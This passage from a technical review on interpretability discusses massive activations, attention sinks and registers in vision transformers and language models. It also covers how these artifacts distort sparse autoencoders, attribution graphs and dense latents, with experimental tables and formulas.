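| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100.0% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

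The finding about global information also holds in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, where outliers score about ten points higher than ordinary patches and the control shows almost no difference. The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-G. In the other two models, ordinary patches already contain very little position information. Outliers give much larger pixel reconstruction errors than ordinary patches in all three models.

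PVT-b2 reverses both results, but its perfect position score may be very weak evidence that the vectors encode position. Its last stage has about 49 tokens, so the top 2% is roughly one token per image. If that token is always in the same place, a probe can score 100% without using any information in the vector.

### Replacing registers with constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needs the image information in its registers. They took four DINOv2 models, each trained with four registers, and averaged each register's vector at each layer over 10,000 ImageNet images. They then ran the models, replacing each register with its mean after every layer. The other tokens still attended to the registers, but the registers' keys and values were the same for every image, so they could no longer pass on any information about it.

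| ImageNet accuracy | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original registers | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Mean registers | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" found no change in three masked autoencoders (MAE), which are trained to fill in hidden parts of an image and also have a spare token. The paper concludes that registers are learned biases, and offers this as an alternative to the idea that they collect global information. In the largest DINOv2 model, all the massive activations were in one of the four registers, which also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer.

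The evidence is weaker for models without registers. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest activations to their means hardly reduced accuracy, as in language models. But this holds only two values constant, and the token's other channels could still carry information about the image.

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) extended the test to tasks that depend on individual patches, including segmentation, which labels each part of an image, and correspondence, which matches patches showing the same point in two images. After every layer, they replaced the registers with zeros, their means, random noise of the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table gives results for two small models. The cosine compares each patch's output vector with the one from the unmodified model.

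| Registers | DINOv2 class | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv2 cosine | DINOv3 class | DINOv3 segmentation | DINOv3 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 71.3% | 1.000 | 62.0% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 0.605 | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
| Means | 67.0% | 71.6% | 0.959 | 62.1% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 0.955 | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| From other images | 67.8% | 71.2% | 0.952 | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

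The pattern was the same for correspondence and for larger versions of both models. Zeroing the registers severely hurts performance, but any realistic replacement is harmless. Zeroing four random patches instead lowered classification accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the damage is specific to registers.

Replacing a model's registers with registers from other images is the most demanding of these tests because it supplies wrong information, while using a mean only removes information. If the model relied on its registers to identify a dog, registers from pictures of cars and teapots should mislead it. But classification accuracy didn't fall in either model.

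The paper contrasts this with the class token, where replacing the token with its mean reduces classification to chance. That result was guaranteed, because the classifier takes the class token as its input and a constant carries no information about the image. The result therefore doesn't show that mean replacement would detect information that one token passes to another.

The paper also claims that registers keep patches from depending on the class token. Zeroing the class token lowered segmentation performance from 70.8% to 33.7% in DINOv2 without registers, but only from 71.3% to 70.7% with them. However, this comparison relies on zeroing, which the paper itself finds misleading. In the model without registers, the patches may need only a plausible constant in place of the class token.

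### Register neurons

Jiang and colleagues traced high-norm tokens to a mechanism much like the one in language models. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons were consistently very active on high-norm patches, and their activity closely matched the locations of all such patches in an image.

Their algorithm for finding these register neurons takes a set of $M$ images and lists the positions $O_i$ in image $i$ whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2-L). For each neuron $n$ in each layer $\ell$ up to the point where high norms emerge, it averages the neuron's activation $a_{\ell,n}$ over those positions:

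$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$$

It then returns the neurons with the highest averages, ten for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-L. The score doesn't compare high-norm patches with ordinary ones, so a neuron that is active everywhere could also rank highly. A high rank alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron creates high norms.

Moving the high-norm tokens provides stronger evidence. For each register neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set its activations on all other patches to zero. If a neuron's activations on four patches are 0.1, 0.2, 9 and 0.1, moving the outlier to the first patch changes them to 9, 0, 0 and 0. The chosen patch then developed a high norm and attracted the class token's attention, while the other patches became normal. The researchers could also arrange the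 high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when they were given the register neurons' high activations. Register neurons therefore differ from other neurons in their output weights. Several of them have large weights in the same few channels, including 408 and 579 in OpenCLIP, much like the neurons that write to the spike channels of language models.

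The same method gives better evidence that high-norm patches lose their local content. CLIP can misclassify an object that has a misleading word written on it. Moving the high norms onto the patches that contain the word cut the success rate of such attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the word with its region's average color, which cut it to 7.6%.

### Registers without training

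Jiang and colleagues also moved the high norms out of the image patches by adding one token filled with zeros to a trained model and redirecting the register neurons' activity to it. This test-time register removed the artifacts from the patches without further training.

Adding an untrained extra token to DINOv2-L worked nearly as well as trained registers. The object discovery score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a model trained with registers. Segmentation improved from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. The model never learned to use the extra token, so the gains probably come from removing high-norm activations from the patch tokens rather than from new information that registers supply.

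But the test-time register does contain information about the image. A linear classifier identified ImageNet classes from it with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from an original high-norm patch. Accuracy was 83.1% from a trained register, 85.6% from the class token and 73.3% from the patch at the center of the image. The central patch is a fairly strong baseline because photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

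Accuracy was 84.5% or 84.6% whether the added token started as zeros, random numbers or the average patch. Since the token starts with no information about the particular image, it must collect most of what it contains through attention. Any token without local content might do the same, because it attends to the whole image and has nothing to preserve. The class information would then be a by-product of attention rather than a sign that the model uses the token as memory. Probing a blank added token on which the register neurons are inactive would test this.

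The model's accuracy depends on these tokens. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, so that no token gets a high norm, lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%.

Jiang and colleagues then showed that a constant can make up for the loss. For each head, they averaged the key and value of the test-time register over 1,000 images. They kept the register neurons at zero and added the averaged key and value to the head's attention, in the same form as the learned biases that removed massive activations from GPT-2. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer.

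This result goes further than fixing the values of registers, because the model no longer has any extra token or high-norm patch in which to store information. It also comes from a model trained without registers, a case the CLIP experiment did not cover. OpenCLIP classifies by comparing the image with written class names, so there was no newly trained classifier to compensate for damaged features.

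Another experiment tested whether one register can replace four. The researchers merged the four trained registers of DINOv2-L into one vector by taking the value with the largest magnitude in each channel. They compared what this vector and the original four contributed to the other tokens in the last attention layer, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.834. They concluded that registers may mainly hold large activations, but probably do something more.

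A cosine of 0.834 leaves about 30% of the contribution's squared length unexplained, so the merged register is only a rough substitute. The unexplained part may not depend on the image, since four registers with different constant vectors would also be hard to merge into one. The result therefore weakens the claim that registers only hold a few large values, but not the claim that they are constants.

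### Information that is present but not needed

A probe can detect information in a token that a particular task does not depend on. Mean replacement tests for that dependence. Parodi and colleagues used both methods on the same models and could decode the class from individual registers, even though replacing the registers' content changed nothing.

The model can work without this information partly because other tokens also contain it. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the class token and the average patch. Adding the registers changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in DINOv2-S, from 85.07% to 84.92% in DINOv2-B and from 86.62% to 86.74% in DINOv2-L. The registers evidently contain little class information that the other tokens lack.

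These extra copies also limit what mean replacement can prove. Suppose the class token gets information about the image both directly from the patches and through a register. Cutting the register route may do no harm even if the model normally uses it, so mean replacement can show that the route isn't needed, but not that it's unused. The swap with other images is better evidence about use, because a route in use would deliver wrong information, and classification didn't suffer.

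In the small DINOv2 model, the registers pass some information about the image, or at least some variation, to the patches. When its registers were replaced with those from other images, the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.952 with the originals, a rotation of about 18 degrees. In DINOv3 the rotation was less than 4 degrees. Linear classifiers for these tasks work equally well without what the DINOv2 registers pass on.

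Normalization may explain why so little gets through, since one very large channel shrinks the others in the next block's input. If a token has 100 channels of size 1 and the model raises one of them to 100, the norm grows about tenfold, as in DINOv2, and the next block receives the other 99 values at a tenth of their usual strength. A linear probe can still read them perfectly by using weights ten times larger. This explanation would apply only where a few channels supply most of the norm, as in the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in CLIP and DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason why the starting value of a test-time register makes no difference.

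As in language models, the amount of attention that the constant vector receives can still vary with all of these replacements, so they don't show whether that variation carries information.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* offers some evidence that the weight matters. It reports both do-nothing sinks and broadcast sinks in DINOv2-G. The do-nothing sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, were concentrated in early and middle layers, while the broadcast sinks were concentrated in deeper layers. In a version of the model trained with registers, the registers became sinks of both kinds, mostly do-nothing ones.

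They then changed the sinks' value vectors in pretrained vision transformers and measured the effect on the final patch vectors:

| Change | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use a sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
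| Remove attention to the sink | Disruptive | Large effect |

The model needs do-nothing sinks only as a harmless place for attention to go, and does not use their contents. Broadcast sinks add something the model needs, but most of it seems to be the same for every image rather than a summary of the current one, since a sink value from another image works nearly as well. This is perhaps the most direct evidence against the memory interpretation, because broadcast sinks looked the most like memory.

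### Tasks that may need the information

Most of the replacement experiments measured ImageNet classification, for which the class token already contains nearly all the information needed. The segmentation and correspondence results make it less likely that registers hold information essential to patch-level tasks, but they don't cover depth estimation. Parodi and colleagues note that fine-tuning, learning from a few examples and image generation also remain untested. ImageNet may be a poor choice even for testing classification, since Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens had only a small advantage over other patch tokens on it. Replacing the registers with their means on the Aircraft, Cars and bird datasets would be a harder test.

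Other networks can use the information in registers. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) extracts a test-time register from a large vision model and uses it as a global prior, a summary of the whole picture, for generating images. As with a probe, the network that uses this information is newly trained, so the result doesn't show that the original vision model relied on it.

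A model can also learn to depend on the content of its registers if its design routes information through them. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates the depth of every pixel and the position of each camera from several images of a scene. Each image has sixteen registers. Some layers process each image separately, while others allow attention across images. In a quarter of these cross-image layers, only the registers can attend across images; in the rest, all tokens can. In the register-only layers, information from one image can reach another only through the registers, which then pass it to the patches of their own image.

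The average error in the reconstructed 3D points was 0.073 with this design and 0.071 when all the shared layers used full attention. The other three quarters of the shared layers still connect all the patches directly, so this small difference doesn't prove that the registers carry much information. But the final registers also help predict the cameras, and the researchers found them useful in robot-control models and for matching scenes to language. These registers are therefore trained to hold specific information, whereas DINOv2 discards its registers at the output.

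Restricting all the shared layers to registers cut the time to process 1,000 images from 240.2 seconds to 11.7, but accuracy dropped considerably. Sixteen registers per image were evidently too few, or too hard to use, to carry all the information that had to pass between images.

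## What sparse autoencoders do with extreme tokens and attention sinks

Massive activations interfere with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two ways. The spike token's activations are so large that they dominate the training loss. The sink also changes what attention heads write at every later token, which is harder to capture because it depends on attention weights that are not part of the SAE's input.

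### One token against fourteen thousand

At the start of training, an SAE reconstructs almost nothing, so each token adds roughly its own squared length to the loss. In the LLaMA2-7B example given earlier, that is about 9.27 million for the spike token and 655 for an ordinary token with a root-mean-square value of 0.4. The 0.4 is an assumption, because Sun, Chen and colleagues report the median but not the root mean square. At 0.4, the spike token adds as much to the loss as about 14,000 ordinary tokens. With 0.3 the figure would be 25,000, and with 0.6 about 6,300. In texts of 128 tokens with one spike each, again assuming 0.4, the spikes make up 99% of the initial loss.

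This imbalance does not last through training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. They split each activation vector into its part along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most, and the remainder, which they call content. A few very long vectors can make one direction dominate the variance, and in seven of the models PC1 accounted for at least 93% of it. The trained SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their remaining error lay along it.

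The more lasting damage is to the score. Researchers often judge an SAE by the share of variance it leaves unexplained, $U$. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{content}} \approx (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content unexplained.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the spike also makes the SAE worse at reconstructing ordinary content. They removed PC1 from the input, trained the SAE on the rest, and added PC1 back to the output, a method they call bypass. The content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. So in most models, squared error harms the score much more than it harms the reconstruction of content.

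### Many latents for one vector

The SAEs use many latents to represent a spike token, although one should be enough because these tokens are rare and their vectors are nearly constant. Half of the ten dictionaries even contain a latent that points closely along PC1. The SAEs are TopK SAEs, a design from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, that keeps only the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 64$, about 63 of the 64 active latents on spike tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with PC1. This isn't due to chance, since only 2.3% of all working latents in GPT-2 are aligned to that degree.

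Suppose the spike is (600, 0), where the first channel is PC1 and the second holds ordinary content. One latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 600 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 500, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second channels cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations, so nothing in the loss favors the single latent. Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents "tiles", and training runs with different random starting weights produce different tiles.

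Tiles also look far more important than they are. A standard way to rank latents is to set each to zero and measure how much the language model's loss rises. Zeroing one tile in the example leaves (300, 400) or (300, −400), which puts an error of 400 into a channel whose normal values may be around 1. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. Removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1 still caused 88% to 100% of the damage in four models, so most of the apparent importance comes from breaking the cancellation between tiles.

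As with massive activations themselves, the replacement value matters. Replacing a latent's value with its mean hardly helps here, because a latent active on one token in 128 has a mean close to zero. When Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active value with another nonzero value of the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred in another run, up from 5.5% with zeroing. GPT-2's tiles probably vary little when active, as one would expect if they rebuild a nearly constant vector. But in Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred.

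The problem comes mainly from how these SAEs enforce sparsity. The table shows the share of the top 50 latents that recur in another run. It compares SAEs that limit the number of active latents (TopK and a version of JumpReLU) with ReLU SAEs that penalize the sum of latent activations.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 97.0% |
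| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 97.0% |

In the example, the single latent has a total size of 600 and the pair 1,000, so a size penalty favors the single latent. Adding a small penalty of this kind to GPT-2's TopK SAEs made different runs agree on the latents. It raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% and left the reconstruction error almost unchanged. But it did not simplify the representation of the spike to one latent. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,307, and they still filled 73% of the top 50.

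Starting one latent exactly on PC1 cut the median number of tiles from 65 to one but raised the content error from 14.9% to 16.5%, so the tiles may help reconstruct something besides the spike.

How much this matters depends on how researchers use the latents. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by editing five latents chosen from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% with the ordinary ranking to 31.9% after they excluded latents aligned with PC1. GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B improved too, but only to 9.0% and 4.2%. When they used 20 selected latents to classify texts, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model.

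### What SAE builders leave out or rescale

Most SAE builders deal with spikes before training. *Gemma Scope* leaves out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, it also skips the fixed prefix before the user's message, because those tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. It then divides all vectors by a single constant, which makes training settings easier to transfer between layers but leaves spike tokens just as large relative to ordinary ones.

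The evaluations also mask the start and end tokens, so the published scores do not cover the start token, where Gemma 2 models often have their massive activations. A researcher who replaces every vector with the SAE's reconstruction would apply the SAE to a start-token vector unlike any in its training data, and could destroy the sink.

Leaving out these tokens also doesn't work for every model. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens, with and without the first token and other special tokens:

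| Model | All tokens | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Pythia and Qwen must also have extreme vectors at later positions, as must Llama when its texts lack the start token. Leaving out the first token is still common, however. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) leaves out the start token of Gemma-2-2B and also whitens some of its inputs, rescaling them so that every principal direction has about the same variance.

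Gao and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4, keep the first token but rescale it. They subtract each vector's mean across channels and then scale the vector to length 1, so every token has the same weight in the loss. The latents therefore contain no information about the original vector's length. They may also omit the spike token's ordinary content, which in the LLaMA2-7B example would be only 0.007% of its squared length. The model's own normalization shrinks that content similarly, so later blocks can hardly use it either, at least until a late layer cancels the spike.

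Rescaling also changes the score. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that in the original units, the unexplained share of the content was 10.9 times that of the total, but only 1.03 times after normalization. A score computed on normalized vectors is therefore much less misleading, and it is not comparable with a score computed on unnormalized vectors.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then divides the error by the squared length of the normalized vector. This last step should change almost nothing, because the normalized vectors already have nearly the same length.

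According to Delisle and Tan, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, removed vectors with extreme norms from its training data but did not publish the cutoff. They therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, each cutoff removed 0.80% of the tokens, or about one per 128-token text, presumably the first. On the remaining tokens, an SAE with 50 active latents left 24% of the variance unexplained. With the extreme tokens included, it left 102% unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average vector.

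Filtering extreme tokens out of an SAE's training data can greatly increase the model's loss if a researcher later runs the SAE on every token. When Delisle and Tan inserted SAEs trained on filtered data into GPT-2, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained on all tokens. On ordinary tokens alone, the filtered SAE was slightly better. The failure comes from preprocessing, and the simple remedy is to keep the model's original vector wherever the filter would have removed it.

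### Vision models with and without registers

Registers can remove the extreme vectors from the model's patches instead of from the SAE's training data. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch vectors of DINOv2-base, excluding the class token and any registers. They compared the ordinary model with one trained with registers, and with the ordinary model after redirecting 50 neurons to a test-time register.

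| DINOv2-base | PC1's share of variance | Total unexplained | Content unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Test-time register | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% |

The difference in the SAEs' content error between models with and without registers is much smaller than the difference in total error, which is more than 30 times higher with registers. The total makes the SAE on the model without registers look better than it is. The content comparison is also only approximate, because PC1 is mostly the spike in the model without registers and ordinary image content in the other two.

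Registers do not make the dictionaries more consistent either. Without registers, 28.8% of latents recurred in another run, compared with 15.9% with trained registers. The experiment used only 512 training images, so larger dictionaries trained on more data may behave differently.

### The sink's effect on every other token

The sink still affects what attention heads write at later tokens, even when the spike token is left out of the SAE's training data. The model adds these head outputs to everything else in the residual stream, so an SAE trained there receives only the sum.

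If the sink's value vector $\mathbf{v}_s$ is sizable, the attention output contains a fixed direction, scaled by how much each token attends to the sink. An SAE can learn a latent for that direction, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some dense latents track the sink in this way. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is close to zero, the SAE has no such direction to learn.

Suppose a head copies the information that a sentence's subject is plural, with a strength of 10 when none of its attention is on the sink. The strength falls to 6 when 40% of the attention is on the sink, and to 0.5 when 95% is. If the SAE's latent for plural subjects has a threshold of 1, it is active at 6 and off at 0.5. When it is off, the SAE gives the same result as for a sentence with no plural subject, and no latent indicates that most of the head's attention was on the sink.

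The attention weight is not part of the vector that the SAE reconstructs, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave it out. A researcher has to record the weight separately.

*Gemma Scope* includes SAEs trained on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix mixes them, so each head's contribution from the sink is still separate. The decoder bias can represent the average contribution but not its variation. If 20 heads had sizable sink vectors and their attention weights on the sink varied independently, the SAE would need at least 20 latents that are active on most tokens, which would use up much of a budget of 64 active latents. The sparsity assumption fails here because the signal is present at almost every token, even though it has few dimensions.

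### How attribution graphs treat attention

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model computes an answer by mapping how its latents influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them at Anthropic with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They kept the original model's attention, and they fixed the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their values on the prompt so that each latent's influence on another would be linear.

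The graph therefore includes the sink's effect without explaining it. If the attention on the sink falls from 95% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the connections from the other tokens through that head become twelve times stronger on average. The graph for each prompt shows these connections at the right strength, but not what moved attention off the sink. Fixing the denominators also hides how a spike suppresses a token's other content, so both of the spike's main effects on later blocks are included in the graph but not explained.

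Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the problem with attention makes the graphs essentially useless on many prompts. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also holds the attention weights and normalization factors fixed.

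Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention scores. They write the vectors at the query token $t$ and the key token $j$ as sums of SAE latents, a bias $\mathbf{b}$ and an error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Up to scaling, the score before the softmax is then

$$z_{t,j} = \Big(\sum_a f_a(t)\,\mathbf{u}_a + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t\Big)^{\!\top} \mathbf{W}_{QK} \Big(\sum_c f_c(j)\,\mathbf{u}_c + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_j\Big)$$

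where $\mathbf{W}_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for the biases and errors. In some heads, the bias on the query side had a large term with latents for names on the key side, which suggests that those heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. A sink should produce a similar pattern, with a large term between the query's bias and the spike.

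But explaining the sink's score does not explain its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues note this limitation in general terms. Their method gives the scores at every position, but it cannot automatically identify which competition between positions matters.

For a sink, the sigmoid formula given earlier gives a fairly simple summary of that competition. The head opens as the quantity inside the sigmoid grows. A small increase in another token's score $z_{t,j}$ raises this quantity by $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ times that increase, where $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ is token $j$'s share of the attention not on the sink. To list approximately what opens or closes the head, one could weight each other token's score terms by its share and subtract the sink's own terms.

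Such a list would still depend on how the SAE represents the spike. If the SAE uses dozens of features to represent it, the sink's key would split into many large terms that partly cancel, and the largest term might differ between training runs. If the SAE's training data left out the start token, much of the key could end up in the error term.

Kamath and colleagues also considered SAEs on attention outputs and a transcoder that spans several tokens. They chose residual-stream SAEs because the errors of the other two build up across layers until they dominate the graph. The drawback of this choice is that influence through the feed-forward blocks is no longer linear.

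One of their interventions suggests how much holding attention weights fixed can hide. To stop the model from copying "Sally", they edited the key-side latents in about 3% to 10% of all heads. When they fixed the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers start to attend to it instead. Measuring how much those later heads attend to the sink before and after the edit would show whether they had been idle.

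## Are dense latents training artifacts or model components?

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be active on few tokens, yet most SAEs learn some dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers can suppress dense latents without losing anything if they are artifacts of SAE training, but suppressing them hides part of the language model if they represent signals that it computes at most tokens. Attention sinks are one possible source of such signals, because a sink head can add a varying amount of a fixed vector at every later token.

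### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested the artifact explanation by retraining. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning all the vectors that combinations of those latents can produce. They removed this subspace from every activation vector and trained a new SAE on the remainder. If the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new training vectors are

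$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned very few dense latents, far fewer than the control SAE, at dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training does not remove dense latents, since their number leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

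If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in other directions, so the result counts against that idea. However, dense latents are active on many tokens, so removing them probably removes more variance than the control does. A stricter control would remove other directions with as much variance.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model's own signals are dense. Suppose ten unrelated concepts, each present at 3% of tokens, have almost the same direction. A single latent for all ten would be active on about 26% of tokens ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). Removing its direction would also remove most of the ten concepts, so a new SAE would have nothing dense to learn there. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

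A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. One would expect this if several signals are present at almost every token. An SAE can represent two signals of sizes $a$ and $b$ along their own directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, or along two others:

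$$a\,\mathbf{u} + b\,\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{a+b}{2}(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})$$

Both versions need about the same number of active latents, so limiting that number does little to steer the SAE toward the model's own directions. The subspace is therefore better evidence about the model than the apparent meaning of any one dense latent.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

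Many dense latents have a partner that points almost exactly the other way. To detect these pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compare latent $i$ with every other latent $j$. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and take the largest product:

$$s_i = \max_{j\ne i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_j)$$

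Cosines of −0.95 and −0.96, for example, give a score of 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both TopK and JumpReLU.

The pairs form because a latent cannot be negative. Suppose a signal along one direction varies between −3 and 3. A latent pointing along that direction can add 2 but not −2, so a second latent covers the negative values. The SAE could instead set its bias to −3 and use a single latent that runs from 0 to 6, but that latent would almost always be active.

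*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves when two latents are better than one for one-dimensional data and an SAE that penalizes the sum of its activations. When that penalty is small, the best bias is the median of the data, because the median has the smallest average distance to the values. If a signal is at its minimum for more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, the values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents.

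For example, a single latent can represent token position in a 1,024-token text with an average activation of about 512 if the bias is at the first position. Moving the bias to the middle lets two latents represent position with a combined average of only 256. Each latent in such a pair is active on at most half of the tokens, which fits the observed range of 10% to 50%.

The SAEs that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied limit or penalize the number of active latents, not their total size. A pair is still useful in these SAEs because a token near the median can leave both latents off. If this explanation is right, pairs should disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative. Dorrell says they do, but gives no measurements.

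Gao and colleagues had noticed pairs of opposite latents in their GPT-2 SAEs and suspected that failed optimization caused them. They conjectured that the less active latent in a pair cancels spurious activations of the other. This would require both latents to be active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that they never are. Pairing therefore seems to come from the design of SAEs, and an analyst should interpret each pair as one signal that can be positive or negative.

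### What dense latents respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, with an automatic test for each:

| Class | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last period |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
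| Near-nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most begin with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (score above 0.75, where chance is 0.5) |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

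Position latents that track sentences and paragraphs occur mostly before layer 10, while those that track the whole text occur throughout the model. Adding line breaks did not change how one paragraph latent behaved, so it seems to track paragraphs rather than the line-break character.

The meaningful-word latents are common in early layers, where many reach a prediction score of about 0.8. Initial-letter latents are dense only in the last layer. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. At layer 25, 114 latents pass the initial-letter test but only 21 of them are dense, so initial-letter signals are not specific to dense latents.

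Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues find that one pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, but that the other dense latents lie mostly outside even the top five components. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed the aligned latents nor added many more.

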